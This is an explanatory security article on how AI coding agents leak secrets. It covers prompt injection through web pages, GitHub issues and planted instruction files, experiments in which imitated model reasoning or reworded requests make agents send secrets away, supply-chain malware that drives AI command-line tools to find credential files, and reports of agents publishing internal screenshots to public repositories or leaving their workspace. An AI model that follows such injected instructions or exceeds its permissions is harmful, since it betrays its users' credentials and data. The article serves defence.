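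Most scanners also can't read images. Glow's *PixelLeak* found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations in public GitHub repositories. Developers had asked their agents for screenshots of a change. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that the agents created public repositories to hold the screenshots because GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change. The images included customer billing records and a payments console. In 93% of cases the repository belonged to an employee's personal account, so a company that scanned only its own repositories would have missed it. Denying the agents permission to create public repositories would have stopped these leaks.

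Redaction replaces a secret with a placeholder before the text reaches the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* recommends that harnesses do this to everything a script prints, which would address the most common pattern in its data. The filter has to recognise a secret to redact it, so, like the scanners, it can miss passwords that look like ordinary text. It also can't catch a secret that a script writes straight to a log file or sends over the network, because that text never passes through the harness.

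Redaction can also interfere with an agent's work. If the agent sees a placeholder in the web shop's settings file, it might save the placeholder over the real password when it edits the file. A credential broker avoids this by adding the password outside the sandbox, so the file the agent edits never contains it.

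## Hidden instructions that turn an agent against its user

An attacker can steal the web shop's database password without logging in to the laptop. A prompt injection in a web page or a bug report can get the agent to send it. Programmers met the same problem in the 1970s.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. The compiler saved usage statistics in a system folder, so the operators gave it permission to write to any file there. The same folder held the company's billing records. Customers could have the compiler save debugging information to a file of their choice, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let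 it overwrite the billing records.

The customer did not have permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and it used that permission on the customer's behalf. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because its authority came from both the operators and the customer, and it had no way to keep the two apart. The code that saved the debugging information was correct when it was written and became dangerous only when the operators gave the compiler the extra permission.

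Tymshare's first fix let a program state whose authority it was using for each request, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not have directed the compiler to it. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from Semgrep, a company that sells code-scanning tools, also recommends capabilities for AI agents.

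Much like the compiler, a coding agent has the developer's authority and reads text written by many other people. The developer might ask it to look up an error message on the web, fix a bug that a stranger reported on GitHub, or try out somebody else's repository. Any of the web pages, the bug report or the repository's files could contain a hidden instruction to read the settings file.

The agent is harder to repair than the compiler, though, because a language model handles the developer's request and the stranger's text in one prompt. The compiler used separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, relates the problem to integrity, which broadly means that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted actions. An agent can't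 follow that rule strictly, because it can't fix a reported bug without letting the bug report influence its work.

### Three conditions for theft

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) identifies three conditions that together make this kind of theft possible. The agent has access to a secret, it reads text from strangers, and it can send data out. An attacker uses the text to instruct the agent to send them the secret. Removing any one condition prevents the theft, even if the model would follow any hidden instruction it read.

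For the web shop, a team could remove each condition like this:

| Condition | How to remove it | What an attacker might still do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can read the database password | Run the test on a dummy database with a dummy password | Get the agent to damage the shop's code |
| The agent reads strangers' text | Give it only material that the team wrote | Steal the password with a corrupted software package |
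| The agent can send data out | Block every destination that a stranger could read | Get the agent to delete customer records |

The last column matters because the argument covers only theft.

Each condition is also broader than it sounds. The secret can be private code, and the agent can leak it through a site it needs for its work. Both were true when Noma Labs got an agent to publish a private file in a GitHub comment.

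An agent can also leak code by pushing it to a Git server. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* covers a finding that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published on 5 December 2026. All 531 sites served the same file, which was presented as a skill for backing up projects and contained instructions for coding agents to copy the project's entire history to an unfamiliar server. Nearly all the sites with a recorded address were in two neighbouring address ranges at one hosting provider, so one operator may well be behind them. Unit 42 doesn't know whether any agent complied. An agent that could push code only to its own team's server would have been unable to comply.

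Strangers' text can also turn up on the developer's own disk. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Forever Security found a planted instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. It contained instructions for coding agents to install a software package already known to be malicious. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but could not determine how the file got there. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code. David advises never starting an agent in Downloads or any other folder that the user doesn't control.

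### Why a model obeys a web page

The harness labels a web page as tool output, which the model should use as information but never obey. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models keep track of such role labels.

Researchers gave an agent a command line and a settings file, then asked it to summarise a web page that contained hidden text. In one version, the hidden text was a command to send the file elsewhere, made to look as if it came from the user. The other version added a passage that imitated the model's own reasoning and concluded that it should comply. The researchers ran 100 attacks and counted an attack as successful if the agent uploaded the file to a remote server.

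The fake command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding the imitation reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70% on all the models.

Further tests suggest that the passage worked mainly because of its style, rather than the quality of its argument. When Ye and colleagues had another model rewrite the imitation reasoning in a different style but keep the same argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

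The researchers also looked inside models with a simple classifier that estimates which role a model assigns to each piece of text. They trained it on identical passages under different labels, so it could learn only from the labels. When they labelled an entire conversation about gardening as the user's words, the parts that sounded like reasoning still scored 85% as reasoning. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data with ordinary fake commands, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier found the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it found the most.

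These attacks targeted o4-mini, the GPT-5 family and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, all from 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a late-2026 model would do. The explanation, that models identify who is speaking by how the text sounds, could remain true for longer. Training a model to refuse known attacks will improve its test scores even if this weakness remains.

### The same leak in different words

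Rahman and Kim gave an agent a dummy secret and told it to send the secret only to one trusted server. They asked it to summarise a web page, and its tools only recorded the actions it attempted, so no data left the machine. Each trial used a clean page and a poisoned one. An attack counted only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one, which excludes leaks that the attack didn't cause.

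GPT-4o never leaked the secret in 200 trials covering ten types of openly worded attack. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 10%, and the smaller open model Llama 3.1 8B in 19.5%. These trials tested only openly worded attacks, so they don't establish that a capable enough model is safe.

The researchers then wrote pages that presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement or gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. GPT-4o now leaked the secret in 40% of trials overall and in every trial with two of the wordings. GPT-4o mini leaked it in 62.5%, although one of those two wordings never worked on it. Five of the six models tested were more vulnerable to the new wordings.

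An attacker who already has a page that works can adapt it with little effort. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of an attack that had already worked on GPT-4o, and the paraphrases' success rates on that model ranged from 0% to 100%. They calculated that an attacker who tried three of them at random would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, but that estimate is based on only these five paraphrases. They also wrote 13 attacks from scratch, and none worked in 130 trials, so writing a new attack by hand seems much harder than adapting one.

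Ordering GPT-4o to protect the secret made little difference. Without the order, the attack's success rate rose from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller change than the variation between two runs of the same test. GPT-4o apparently followed the page's instructions because the leak looked like part of its task, so it never weighed them against the order.

The defences produced very different results:

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded |
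|---|---|
| Allow data to go only to listed destinations | 0% |
| Keep the secret away from the component that reads the page | 0% |
| Forbid disclosure of the secret "in any form" | 0%, but 48.8% without that phrase |
| Train the model to resist injected instructions (SecAlign) | 32.5% |
| Put the page in a separate channel from the instructions | 38.8% |
| Check outgoing text for the secret | 100% with an encoding that the filter didn't cover |

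The first two defences each remove a condition for theft, and they work even if nobody recognises the attack. But a list of permitted destinations blocks legitimate traffic to other places, and the agent with the separated secret completed only about 90% of its normal work. The list also fails if an attacker can read what the agent posts at a permitted destination, as in the Noma Labs case.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the experiment was simpler than real coding work because the agent made one decision with the secret already in its prompt. Rahman and Kim also tried the attacks on the ChatGPT product, and none of the 48 trials leaked the secret. They could not tell which protection was responsible, and a true leak rate of about 6% could still produce that result.

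### The Copilot CLI test and GitHub's reply

In October 2026, researchers at the security company Adversa AI reported a test of GitHub Copilot CLI, a commercial coding agent. They ran the agent in autopilot mode, in which it carries out steps without stopping for approval, and asked it to read one web page (Heaton, 2026, *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*). The page contained scrambled instructions that safety filters could not read, along with the means to unscramble them. The agent decoded the instructions and followed them. A file of production secrets reached the researchers' server 28 seconds later, and nothing on the screen showed that the file had left the machine.

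One model carried out the attack in 50% of attempts, while two others refused. Heaton doesn't give the number of attempts, so the 50% could be rough. When Copilot selects the model automatically, the user doesn't see which one is running. Heaton recommends choosing the model by hand. That would have helped against this page but might not help against others, since Rahman and Kim found that models fail on different wordings.

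Whichever model the agent used, any of three changes would have stopped the theft: keeping the production secrets off the machine, keeping the agent away from unfamiliar pages, or blocking the connection to the researchers' server. Turning autopilot off would have given the user a chance to refuse.

GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability. According to Heaton's summary of its position, as reported by The Register, the user chose to point the agent at untrusted content. The reply has some merit, since Autopilot is optional and no company can vet every page on the web. Any agent that can read pages, open files and use the network carries a similar risk, so GitHub could not remove it entirely without making the product much less useful.

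Still, a user who asks an agent to read a page hasn't agreed to send the page's author a password file. People also choose which sites to visit in a browser, but browser makers would treat it as a serious flaw if a site could read files from the disk without permission. Choosing a mode is also a weak sign of consent, because one key combination cycles through standard, plan and autopilot modes, according to GitHub's *Command-line commands*. Under automatic selection, GitHub's product picks the model, and that choice made the difference between refusal and theft in half of the attempts.

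The label matters because companies usually fix vulnerabilities and publish notices about them. GitHub had already turned down a different report about Copilot CLI in February 2026. According to PromptArmor, the security company that submitted it, GitHub confirmed the findings but closed the report the next day as a known issue that did not pose "a significant security risk". GitHub added that it might make the feature stricter later. Teams that use the tool should probably plan as if no fix is coming.

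### How a stranger's issue could reach a vendor's secrets

An attacker can get instructions to an agent on a CI runner without waiting for a developer to open a malicious page. Anyone with a GitHub account can usually file an issue (a bug report or request) in a public repository, and some projects automatically run an agent to sort each new issue. The CI job running the agent may hold credentials for changing the code or publishing the software.

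At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented the same class of flaw in Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex (Witts, 2026, *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*). The flaws let an outsider run commands and steal CI secrets. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) adds that one untrusted issue was enough to do this, and that Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories with default configurations. Teams that copied the vendors' setup were probably exposed too.

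The attacks required a job that read outsiders' issues, had access to secrets and gave the agent tools it could misuse. According to SC Media, the Gemini CLI flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker might have been able to use Claude Code to obtain API tokens and change the repository. A later Claude Code flaw let an attacker steal data by sending it in requests to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A list of permitted destinations that included Hugging Face might not have stopped this.

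The basic fix is to keep valuable credentials and permissions away from the job that reads issues. An agent that only sorts issues needs permission to add labels but not a publishing token. Teams can also let only trusted colleagues start the agent, as OpenAI's checklist recommends, but this protects less if strangers can still influence what the agent reads. Tenki, a company that sells an automated code reviewer, describes a demonstration by the researcher RyotaK in which an attacker used one poorly protected job to alter a trusted user's issue before a more privileged agent read it.

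Microsoft (2026) reported in June that Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs the agent on CI runners, could expose secrets when it processed untrusted content. In November, *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) described an attack that began with a prompt injection against the agent that labels issues in OpenAI's Codex repository. The attack combined this with a sandbox escape and a corrupted build cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. The chain led towards a backdoor in the Codex package on npm, which could have put everyone who installed the next version at risk.

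Attackers had already used this method in February 2026 against Cline, another coding agent. They hid instructions in the title of an issue, which Cline's issue-sorting agent read. Tenki reports that they stole a token for publishing to npm and released an unauthorised version of Cline. That version was online for less than eight hours and only installed another AI agent, which was harmless, but the attackers could have used the same token to publish something much worse. The theft would have failed if the issue-sorting job had no way to reach the publishing token.

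### How far to rely on the model's refusal

Models refuse many injected instructions, and crude attacks on capable models often fail. But a low success rate on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying. Ye and colleagues cite research in which human testers almost always got past models that had near-perfect scores on safety tests.

Even a low success rate is a problem when many agents read the same text. If hidden instructions on a page work against 2% of agents and 100 agents read it, the chance that at least one complies is about 87%, assuming independent attempts. A campaign across 531 websites could reach far more than 100 agents.

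The most recent rates here are from Adversa's October 2026 tests, in which two models refused the attack and another carried it out half the time. Newer models may well resist the older attacks of Ye and colleagues or Rahman and Kim, because developers can train them on published examples. In the Copilot CLI test, however, at least one model in a current product still failed badly against a new attack.

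A separate check can help. Rahman and Kim used a detector that only had to decide whether a page contained an injection. It caught all their reworded attacks, including those that GPT-4o followed, and raised no false alarms. But they had written those pages to fool the agent, and an attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both.

### How far to rely on human approval

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions can stop an attack even after the model has started following hidden instructions, but only if someone is there to read the requests. There is usually nobody to do this on a CI runner. A single task on a laptop can produce hundreds of actions, and autopilot or a permanent "don't ask again" setting removes many of the approval prompts.

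How well developer approval works depends on how often people catch a harmful request among many routine ones, which neither the two experiments nor the Copilot CLI test measured. The percentage of requests that developers approve wouldn't show this, because nearly all requests are harmless and a developer who approves nearly all of them may be right to.

An approval request also has to show the user the danger. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, demonstrated how a repository that looked clean could put a Claude Code user's credentials at risk. Because it looked clean, a careful developer might have approved work on it. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* describes GhostApproval, a flaw Wiz found in six coding assistants. A malicious repository could get an assistant to leave its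 permitted workspace silently, so the user had no good opportunity to object. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw, and there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

Some products reduce the number of approval prompts by letting a model decide which actions are safe. The model may well catch more than a tired developer would, but researchers point out in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* that an attacker then has to convince only the AI that malicious code is safe to run.

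Requiring a person's approval is most useful for a few rare actions that are easy to judge. Abbi Labs suggests requiring it before an agent adds a new Git server or pushes code. A developer who gets such a request once a month has a fair chance of noticing an unfamiliar server name, but is much less likely to notice it in the two-hundredth request of the day.

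## Malicious software on the agent's machine

A compromised software package can steal the web shop's database password without deceiving a model, because its code runs under the developer's account. Coding agents add to the problem by installing packages themselves, sometimes with nobody watching, and by leaving new credentials on the disk that attackers can steal.

### How the code arrives

Most software projects depend on packages that strangers wrote, and those packages depend on others. npm lets a package include an install script, which can run automatically during installation. An attacker who publishes a new version of a popular package can therefore run code on many machines before anyone uses that version.

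Malware can also arrive through editor extensions, which are small programs that add features to a code editor and often have broad access to the user's files. The security company 7AI describes a campaign that spread credential-stealing malware through corrupted extensions for the VS Code editor, sponsored search results and fake Claude pages.

Malicious code can also arrive in a project's settings files. Many editors and agents run commands listed in these files so that everyone on a team gets the same setup. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that attackers were sending developers malicious projects disguised as job tests. Some used the settings files to run malicious code as soon as the developer opened the folder in VS Code and marked it as trusted. Others waited until the developer started the application, and some of these then sent its environment variables to the attackers. VS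 Code's Restricted Mode blocks automatic tasks until the user trusts the folder, but it can't make the application itself safe to run. An agent asked to get such a project working would probably start the application.

Claude Code had three flaws of this kind, which Anthropic fixed between August and December 2025. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that a project's settings could run commands after the user accepted a general trust prompt that didn't mention them. Other settings could start programs before the user had answered the prompt. The third flaw also took effect before the user answered. It let a project change the address Claude Code used to reach its model, so that Claude Code sent the user's API key to an attacker's server. Claude Code now waits for the user's agreement, but a project's settings can still run commands once the user agrees.

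### The Nx compromise of August 2025

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, with about six million installs a week. Its maintainers ran a CI job that checked the titles of proposed changes. The job had the repository's own permissions even when a stranger proposed the change, and a flaw let text in the title run as a command.

Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's account of the attack, that two other settings made the flaw much worse. CI jobs could write to the repository, an old GitHub default, and other software could start the publishing job remotely. The attacker used this access to run altered code in the publishing job and steal the team's npm token. According to a timeline in Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem*, a researcher publicly pointed out the flaw on 21 August. The team tried to withdraw the faulty job the next day, but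 the attacker could still reach it and took the token on 24 August.

The first poisoned version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, and npm removed the affected versions about four hours later, at 02:44 UTC on 27 August (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025, *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*). Sources date the attack to 26 or 27 August because it continued past midnight.

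The install script collected the user's GitHub token, npm settings and environment variables, and looked for SSH keys, `.env` files and cryptocurrency wallets. It then created a public repository in the user's GitHub account and uploaded everything there. It also changed the user's startup files so that opening a new terminal could shut the computer down. The script could steal data only on Linux or macOS machines that ran install scripts, and it could upload the data only if a user was logged in to GitHub's command-line tool.

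GitGuardian (2025) counted 2,349 different secrets in 1,079 of these public repositories, and about half still worked when it tested them. The most common types were credentials for GitHub, npm, AWS and OpenAI. GitGuardian also found that 85% of the infected systems ran macOS, and suggested that the attackers might have targeted Mac users or that Nx users prefer Macs. Gooding and colleagues found that the malware stopped immediately on Windows, which must explain at least some of that figure.

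Stolen data kept appearing on 27 August for more than ten hours after npm removed the packages, presumably because some machines still had saved copies of them. GitHub quickly deleted most of the public repositories, but attackers later used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public. The theft also led to an intrusion into AWS.

### Whether the AI search helped the thieves

The Nx malware also tried to use the victim's own AI tools. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q, and ran them without the usual permission checks. It prompted them to list files that might contain something valuable and, in the main package, instructed them not to open those files. The malware then read the listed files itself. Asking only for file names probably made the request less likely to trigger a refusal.

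GitGuardian found that the malware targeted AI tools on 366 systems, but the tools produced the list on only 95 (26%). Some models explicitly refused, and GitGuardian suspects that many did. A tool could also have failed because the user wasn't logged in or the search ran out of time, so the other 271 cases can't all be counted as refusals. The 95 successes are also hard to interpret because GitGuardian counted the lists, not the secrets the malware found through them.

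The malware didn't need AI to take the GitHub token, the npm settings or the environment variables. According to Gooding and colleagues' analysis, it took the contents of other files only if the AI had listed them. The AI search therefore probably let it steal more from some of those 95 machines, but only because the malware had no ordinary file search of its own.

An ordinary search would almost certainly have worked better. Developers keep most of their secrets in predictable places, and a program with a fixed list of those places can check them in seconds with no risk of refusal. Shai-Hulud 2 used a conventional secret scanner, which found something in most of the infections where it ran, according to GitGuardian. The August 2026 version relied on a fixed list.

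A model might still find a password in an oddly named file that isn't on any list. It could also read data that isn't on the disk, such as a team's support tickets, if the user had connected it to them. The Nx malware attempted only a file search, so its poor results are weak evidence about what a more ambitious attacker could do with a logged-in agent.

### Shai-Hulud and the settings it leaves behind

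Shai-Hulud is a worm that can use the credentials it steals to spread. It first appeared in September 2025, according to Akamai, a cloud and security company. It stole a token for publishing to npm, found every package that the token could change, added itself to each one and published the infected versions. It returned in November and December. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a new version, Mini Shai-Hulud, and released its source code, so other people may be behind the later waves.

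The August 2026 wave began at 09:35 UTC on 4 August with keyv, a data-storage package with over 600 million downloads a month. GitGuardian reports that it reached more than 800 packages, the last about 15 hours later. The worm could spread through a stolen npm token only if the token could publish without a second login factor, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026). Maintainers who avoided such tokens could still lose their secrets, but the worm couldn't use their npm tokens to infect their packages.

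This version also planted settings that ran the malware when someone opened an infected project in Claude Code or VS Code. With the right kind of GitHub token, the malware could add these settings to up to 50 branches (parallel versions of the code) in each repository. The changes appeared under the author name "claude", so a busy team might have mistaken them for an agent's routine work.

A colleague who had never installed the package could then infect their machine with the worm by opening the team's repository. A trust prompt offers little protection, because people have good reason to trust their team's code. Uninstalling the package doesn't remove the planted settings.

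Defences that worked against one wave may fail against the next. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) describes four npm releases in September that got past npm's malware scanning even though they contained an already documented version of the worm. npm can also attach a signed record that shows which repository and build process produced a package. The poisoned Nx versions lacked this record, which helped the Nx team detect the attack, although npm still let people install them. In the October attack on a package from the cloud company Tensorlake, a check of the package's origin would probably have found nothing wrong, because the attackers added their files to the real repository under a maintainer's name and the project's own release process published the result.

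The Tensorlake malware stole the settings and MCP files of Claude, Cursor, Kiro, Windsurf and Zed, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). It also kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner revoked the token, the malware ran more code from the attacker, probably to destroy data. So it seems safer to shut down an infected machine first, then revoke its tokens from another machine.

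### LiteLLM and unattended installation

LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program use models from many providers, so the machines that run it often hold API keys for several of them. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry of Python packages. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token that leaked through a compromised copy of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in their build system.

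LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables. Willison's *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (2026) explains that one version ran only when a program loaded the infected part of the library. The other ran every time Python started on a machine where it was installed, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. Neither version needed an npm-style install script.

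The AI company FutureSearch noticed the attack because a plugin in Cursor crashed a computer. The plugin was an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM and had automatically downloaded a poisoned version of that package. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), a bug made the malware start copies of itself until the machine ran out of resources. Without that bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer.

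An agent might install a package to get past an error, as one of hundreds of steps, whereas a developer who installs it by hand chooses when to do so and may already have seen a warning about it. The agent will often get the newest version, which is the most likely to be compromised during an attack, and any install script runs before anyone reviews the agent's work.

Other tools also install software unattended. During the Nx attack, the Nx extension for VS Code automatically ran the newest version of Nx, according to isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*, so some victims may have only opened their editor. Published victim counts don't separate installations by agents from those by people, so it's unclear how much agents have added to the total.

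### What thieves do with the keys to an agent

Infostealers are programs that copy saved logins from a computer and send them to a criminal. One, Aoki, appeared in 2026 and originally took data from browsers, password managers and cryptocurrency wallets. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that the security company Symantec found newer versions in October that also took keys and tokens for Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and GitHub Copilot, among others.

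Symantec's researchers compare a stolen model key to stolen card data, since a thief can sell it or use it at the victim's expense. They add that an AI credential may also give access to the developer's repositories and cloud services. But Gen Digital, which makes antivirus software, points out that a stolen agent configuration doesn't unlock every connected service, since some use short-lived credentials or require a fresh login.

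A model key can also give access to files. Donenfeld and Vanunu found in tests that someone with a stolen Anthropic key could read, add and delete files in the key's shared workspace, including files that colleagues had uploaded. Anthropic's service blocked direct downloads of uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by having the model make a copy.

OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, also runs Console, a service that stores a team's model keys centrally so that members never have to handle them. In October 2026, an intruder got into an old Console system that OpenCode was about to shut down, and may have obtained customers' keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers.

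OpenCode linked the breach to a "large-scale distillation attack" that affected 1.4% of Console users (Poireault, 2026, *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which takes a huge number of requests. With stolen keys, the attackers would make the victims pay for those requests and spread them over many genuine accounts, making them harder for the provider to spot. OpenCode's statement doesn't explain exactly how the attackers used the keys, but distillation through the victims' accounts seems most likely.

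This case involved no malware on a developer's laptop. Console's design would have protected a team against Aoki by keeping the shared keys off its members' machines, but it also put many teams' keys in one place. Giving each project its own key with a spending limit would have reduced the damage in both cases.

### How well package and extension controls work

The table shows what three common precautions would probably have done for a developer who already had a clean version of the software.

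| Attack | Block install scripts | Pin exact versions | Wait three days before updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Stops it | Stops it, unless another tool fetches the newest version | Stops it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No effect | Stops it | Stops it |
| keyv and related packages, August 2026 | Stops infection during installation | Stops infection during installation | Stops infection during installation |
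| Malicious settings in a repository | No effect | No effect | No effect |

npm has blocked the type of install script used in the August 2026 attack by default since version 12. The worm still reached more than 800 packages, so many of the machines involved presumably had older versions or had turned scripts back on. Some legitimate packages need their scripts, and an agent might turn them on again to fix a failed installation. It makes sense to keep this setting somewhere the agent can't change it. Even with scripts blocked, malicious code can run later, when a program uses the package.

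Pinning means recording the exact version of each package to install, usually in a lock file that also covers indirect dependencies. The official LiteLLM container image used pinned versions and was not affected by the attack. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two poisoned versions in 46 minutes. Most downloads of the more popular poisoned version came through pip, an installer that often picks the newest version. Downloads of safe versions came more often through uv, an installer that many people use with lock files. But uv also downloaded that poisoned version 8,901 times, so the choice of installer is not enough without a lock file.

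The keyv attack shows why a pinned version has to be exact. Many projects accept any small update within a range, and the security company Cycode found that such projects could silently install poisoned versions of related packages such as cache-manager. The poisoned keyv was a major new version outside the usual range, so it reached only people who had asked for the latest release or already used that version line. Pinning can't help when an agent adds a package for the first time, because there is no earlier version to keep.

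A delay covers that case if the package manager also applies it to new packages. In September 2026, Willison said that waiting a few days was probably the best current defence, in the hope that somebody else would spot the attack first. Attacks could still be found if everybody waited, because security companies scan new packages automatically. The scanner run by Socket, Gooding and colleagues' company, flagged the Nx packages shortly after publication, and Elastic Security Labs received an alert about keyv within about an hour.

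This defence probably looks more effective than it is, though, because researchers mostly write about the attacks they find. Malware that stayed quiet for a month would get past a three-day wait, and people discovered the LiteLLM malware partly because it had a bug. Waiting also delays security fixes, so teams need a way to make exceptions for urgent ones, preferably with a person making the decision rather than the agent.

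Delaying installation is less reliable for extensions and skills, since scanners seem slower to recognise malicious ones. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a skill that instructed agents to send away API keys and had gone almost two months without being detected on VirusTotal, Google's file-scanning service. A VS Code extension containing well-known protest software had no detections after more than a week. A company can do better by allowing only extensions and skills that it has reviewed, and by reviewing updates too, since an attacker who hijacks a publisher's account can add malicious code to a previously safe extension.

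For unfamiliar projects, Microsoft recommends using Restricted Mode by default and checking any automatic tasks before trusting the folder. Teams also need to protect their own repositories against settings like those the August worm planted. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra suggest that teams define which agent settings and instruction files a repository may contain and review every change to them. That review has to happen before anyone opens the changed branch in an editor or agent that already trusts the project.

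## What a sandbox protects and what it leaves open

Blocking install scripts, pinning versions and delaying updates are meant to keep malicious code off the machine. A sandbox limits the harm if the code runs anyway. It enforces the same limits on commands the developer asked for, commands that came from hidden instructions, and corrupted packages the agent installed.

### Four boundaries

Companies use the word "sandbox" for quite different products, so it helps to ask about four boundaries separately.

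| Boundary | What it limits | What a hijacked agent could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Which files a command can read and which it can change | Read SSH keys, or alter a startup file that runs later |
| Processes | Which other programs a command can inspect or control | Get a program outside the sandbox to act for it |
| Network | Which addresses a command can contact | Send what it has read to an attacker |
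| Identity | Which account the command runs under | Use all of the developer's rights |

A gap in one of a sandbox's boundaries can let an agent get past another. Anthropic warns that an agent with no network limits could send SSH keys off the machine, and that one with no file limits could tamper with the system to gain network access. Docker, a widely used program for running containers, is a common gap in the process boundary because it has broad rights on the host. A sandboxed command that can send requests to Docker can effectively reach the whole machine.

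The Windows version of Codex shows why it matters which account a sandboxed command runs under. Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a first prototype that ran commands under the developer's own account with reduced rights to change files. OpenAI wanted the prototype to work without administrator rights, which Windows Firewall rules generally require, so it instead changed settings that network tools normally follow to make their connections fail. A program that ignored the settings could still connect. OpenAI then looked for a stronger block but found that the firewall could not single out sandboxed commands while they ran under the developer's own account.

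The current version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox needs administrator rights during setup to create two extra Windows accounts and a firewall rule that blocks one of them from the network. This makes the network boundary much stronger. A new Windows account normally can't read another user's home folder, which would have protected the developer's keys. But OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer could, so the setup program gives the new accounts read access to that folder, and the separate accounts do little to hide secrets.

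### What the sandbox shares with the host

The main kinds of sandbox differ in what they share with the host. Some share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and the network.

| Kind | Shared with the host | Separate from the host |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions, such as Seatbelt on macOS or bubblewrap on Linux | Kernel, installed tools, and all files that no rule blocks | Only the rules for the restricted programs |
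| Container | Kernel, and any folders the team chooses to share | Files and installed tools |
| Small virtual machine | Physical hardware, and any folders the team chooses to share | Kernel, files and installed tools |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation. An attacker who finds a serious bug in a shared kernel may be able to break out of a container or a restricted command. In a virtual machine, the same bug would give them control of only the virtual machine's own kernel. One open-source sandbox for Claude does not defend against kernel attacks, according to *Deliberately exposed and out of scope*.

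For protecting credentials, which folders a sandbox shares with the agent usually matters more than how well it isolates the kernel. An attacker who can get the agent to read a password file doesn't need a kernel bug. A virtual machine that shares the developer's whole home folder protects the SSH keys less well than a simple rule that blocks commands from reading them.

A virtual machine also makes some work harder. OpenAI considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, for Codex. It rejected it because Codex needs to work directly on the developer's files with the developer's tools, according to Wiesen, and because Windows Home doesn't include Windows Sandbox.

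Teams also need to check which parts of the agent run inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands, but not the agent's file-reading tool, MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). A developer who blocks shell commands from reading a password file must therefore add a separate permission rule to block the file-reading tool too. Running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine puts every part behind the same boundary.

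Programs on the host can weaken a virtual machine because they control it. In July 2026, the security company Armadin described a way past the isolation and network limits of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, on Windows, according to SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026). Anthropic replied that this was not a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. The reply is mostly convincing, since someone who can run code on a laptop can usually read the owner's files without attacking the sandbox. The finding is also weak evidence that an agent could escape by itself. It matters more to a company that relies on Cowork's network limits even on an already infected computer.

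### What three coding agents allow by default

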